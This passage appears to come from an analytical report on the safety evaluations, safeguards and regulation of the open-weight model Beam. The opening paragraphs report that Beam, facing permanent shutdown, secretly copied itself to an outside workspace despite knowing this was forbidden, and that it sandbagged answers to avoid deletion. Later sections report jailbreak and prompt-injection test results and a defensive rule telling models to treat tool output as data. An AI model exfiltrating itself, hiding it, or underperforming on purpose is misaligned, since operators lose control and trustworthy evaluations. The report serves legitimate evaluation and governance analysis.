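Beam did worse on unauthorized persistence, with a violation in 30% of audits, all from one of the category's three scenarios. In that scenario, Beam learned that it would be shut down permanently before it could finish its job, so it began copying itself to an outside workspace where a copy could complete the work. It told nobody, and it had usually acknowledged in its reasoning that the export was not allowed. The scenario made up about a third of the audits, so Beam must have done this in roughly nine out of ten audits that used it.

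Reflection considers the behavior task-driven, because Beam acted to finish the job and showed no sign of self-preservation. But an operator who has forbidden the export of a model has the same problem whatever the cause. Reflection's framework lists self-replication and weight exfiltration among the behaviors that could justify its worst rating. However, some other models scored zero only because they failed to detect that the shutdown would interrupt their work, and no test showed that Beam could get past real security controls.

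A separate test measured sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. Reflection told Beam that showing advanced knowledge would lead to its deletion, and Beam gave wrong answers often enough to measure. GLM-5.3-Flash did so too rarely to receive a score. A monitor that read Beam's output detected the sandbagging with high accuracy, but this helps only companies that record the output and check it.

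Reflection is also testing Beam outside constructed scenarios. Reflection and Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in real businesses, have put Beam in charge of a vending business in Reflection's New York office. Beam sets prices and finds suppliers, while people approve bank transfers. The study is still running.

### Refusals and planted instructions

Reflection built its own test of refusals, Iris Safety Evaluations, with human-written conversations in 15 categories of harm. Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests, the highest rate among the open models compared, and complied with 81.5% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. It failed to help with about one in eight of the clearly innocent ones. Ordinary users will see far fewer refusals. Beam refused or redirected 3.4% of 100,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, a rate similar to its competitors'.

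Beam had an advantage on Iris because the judge that rewarded the safety teacher during training worked much like the judge in the test. Its lead also disappears in agent work, which Reflection mainly built it for. In one test, a simulated malicious user started with a legitimate task, then pushed the agent toward a harmful one over up to 15 turns. In another, the agent had to read material containing a planted instruction, such as an email telling it to forward a security code.

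| Model | Complied with the malicious user | Followed the planted instruction | With Mirror's added rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 14.5% | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 7.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 9.8% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Inkling | 37.0% | 43.4% | 1.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 47.0% | 32.5% | 5.2% |

Beam is much safer here than the two American models in the table but less safe than the three Chinese models. The second column matters for a company that wants an agent to read outside email, because its employees are more likely to expose the agent to a planted instruction than to ask it for help with a crime.

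The last column shows the effect of a short rule that Reflection includes in Mirror's prompt. The rule tells the model to treat whatever its tools return as data and to take instructions only from the user. It works well against this attack, but Reflection used the same attack message throughout. An attacker who adapts the message to Beam could succeed more often.

### Which safeguards come with the download

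| Where the safeguard sits | Example | When a company runs Beam itself |
|---|---|---|
| In the weights | Trained refusals | Included, but fine-tuning can weaken them |
| In the harness | Mirror's rule on planted instructions | Included only with Mirror, unless the company copies the rule |
| In a separate filter | A second model that checks requests and answers | The company has to add one |
| In the host's rules | Accounts, usage limits, logs and bans | The company has to write and enforce its own |

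A company that self-hosts Beam therefore takes over most of the work that a host would do. It decides who may use the model, what to record, and who investigates when an agent does something strange. Because of the persistence result, it should also prevent Beam's agents from reading the weight files or sending large files out of the network. It also answers to its own customers for any harm, since Beam comes without a warranty.

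OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, available under Apache 2.0, are ready-made filters that classify content against a policy the user provides, so a hospital and a game studio could run the same filter with different policies. If anyone can see the model's reasoning, the filter should check that as well as the answers. Ubicloud, a cloud company, didn't test Beam, but in tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Nemotron 3 Ultra it found cases where the answer was acceptable but the reasoning contained the secret or forbidden content. Ubicloud also found that Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model, resisted adaptive attacks much better.

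Compressing the weights has little effect on how often the model refuses harmful requests. The NVFP4 edition refused or redirected 88.5% of harmful requests in Iris, and the 8-bit edition 89.7%. Reflection says hostile instructions from an application's developer may have a larger effect, and whoever runs the model controls those instructions.

### Fine-tuning and the durability of safeguards

Companies can use the evaluation tools that Deutscher describes to check whether fine-tuning has weakened Beam's refusals. In November, Reflection said it would also publish Iris in the coming weeks.

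Such tests need a lot of examples. Suppose a company tries 200 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, and the refusal rate falls from 89% to 85%. Chance alone typically shifts the difference by about three points, so the drop may mean nothing. With 2,000 requests, chance typically shifts it by about one point, so the same drop is a real warning. The company should test harmless requests too, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones.

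These tools help people who want to keep the safeguards. They can't stop anyone from removing them, and the license allows it.

Research suggests that leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model works better than teaching the model to refuse. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered biological-threat material out of the pretraining data of models with about 7 billion parameters. The models resisted attempts to train the knowledge back in for up to 300 million tokens, over ten times as many as models with safeguards added after pretraining. But they could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt.

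Reflection's filtering before pretraining was less specific. It removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data, and Reflection describes filters for individual harms as a future step. Elsewhere in the same report, Reflection says it excluded material such as malware code and collections of exploits from training, but it is unclear how thoroughly.

Moonshot went further in public with Kimi K3.1 Pro, from which it removed cyberattack material during training. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, against 33% for its predecessor, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The drop erased only about a sixth of the improvement over the predecessor, probably because hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which every coding model needs. For the same reason, Reflection could not have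 made Beam good at programming but incapable of hacking just by choosing its data more carefully. Filtering looks more promising for biology, where a developer can remove specialized facts without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

A developer can also estimate the worst case by fine-tuning its own model for misuse before release. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They found that even the fine-tuned model was less capable in biology and hacking than OpenAI's closed o3. Reflection doesn't list such a test among the evidence for its four ratings.

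That is the most important gap in the evidence, though perhaps smaller than it seems. Beam rarely refused to answer during the capability tests. It declined 4.9% of questions on an advanced biology test, for instance, so removing its refusals would hardly have raised that score. But training it on new dangerous material could raise the score, and only a test like OpenAI's would show by how much.

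### Open inspection and unseen misuse

Reflection argues that open weights make AI safer because researchers can inspect and stress-test a model to find its weaknesses. The argument has some merit, since an outside researcher can repeat the self-copying test on the exact version that companies use, study the model's internal calculations and publish the results without Reflection's permission. The maker of a closed model can change the version or close the researcher's account.

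Finding a flaw, however, doesn't fix the copies of Beam that people have already downloaded. Most users of ordinary software install security updates because the flaws threaten them, but someone who uses Beam to write scam messages has no reason to install a version that refuses. A hosting provider can notice that one account has requested 10,000 scam messages and close the account, but nobody can watch for such misuse on a private machine.

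The industry letter published by Nvidia and Microsoft concedes that developers can't control weights once they're released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But it argues that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models to detect and simulate attacks. It adds that closed models aren't inherently safe, since people can steal or misuse them too.

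The reply that open weights also help defenders is convincing for cybersecurity, where a company can use Beam to find and fix flaws in its own code before an attacker exploits them. It is weaker for biology, because a better model doesn't by itself supply vaccines, and biological defenses take months or years to build. The disagreement has limited practical effect at Beam's level of capability, because similar models are already public. It will matter more for the larger model that Reflection is training.

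Reflection AI's job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff* describes "trusted access programs" that would give vetted security teams the company's defensive tools and, over time, more capable models. That sounds closer to how closed laboratories handle their most dangerous capabilities than to publishing weights for everyone. Reflection is also in the early stages of laboratory trials to test more capable models for biological risk.

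### Review duties in the United States and Europe

Reflection could publish Beam without waiting for a federal security review because open-weight models are exempt, under an exemption that FutureSearch dates to August 2026. Voluntary testing is still possible, and the job advertisement mentions work with government AI safety institutes, but only as something a new employee would do. The outside evaluators Reflection names for Beam, such as Gray Swan and Irregular, are private companies.

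Exempting open-weight releases from review seems odd, because they are the only kind that nobody can withdraw. The best argument for exempting them is that American open models trail the strongest closed ones, so a review would mostly delay abilities that people can already get elsewhere. That argument weakens as open models improve.

California's SB 53 requires safety disclosures from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Training Beam probably took about a tenth of that. If the chips had worked as efficiently in reinforcement learning as in pretraining, the two stages together would come to about 1.1 × 10^25 operations.

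That figure is just above the European Union's threshold for presumed systemic risk, but the true total may be below it because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently. If Beam is above the threshold, Reflection has to notify the European Commission, test the model for systemic risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft, although this last duty has little effect once the weights are public. If Beam is below it, the main duties are a copyright policy and a summary of the training content.

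A European company that fine-tunes Beam will rarely take on the duties of a model's maker. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, it generally does so only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. A third of Beam's pretraining alone would be about a million chip-hours, far more than an insurer needs to adapt Beam to its claims. The company still has to follow the rules that apply to any product it builds with Beam.
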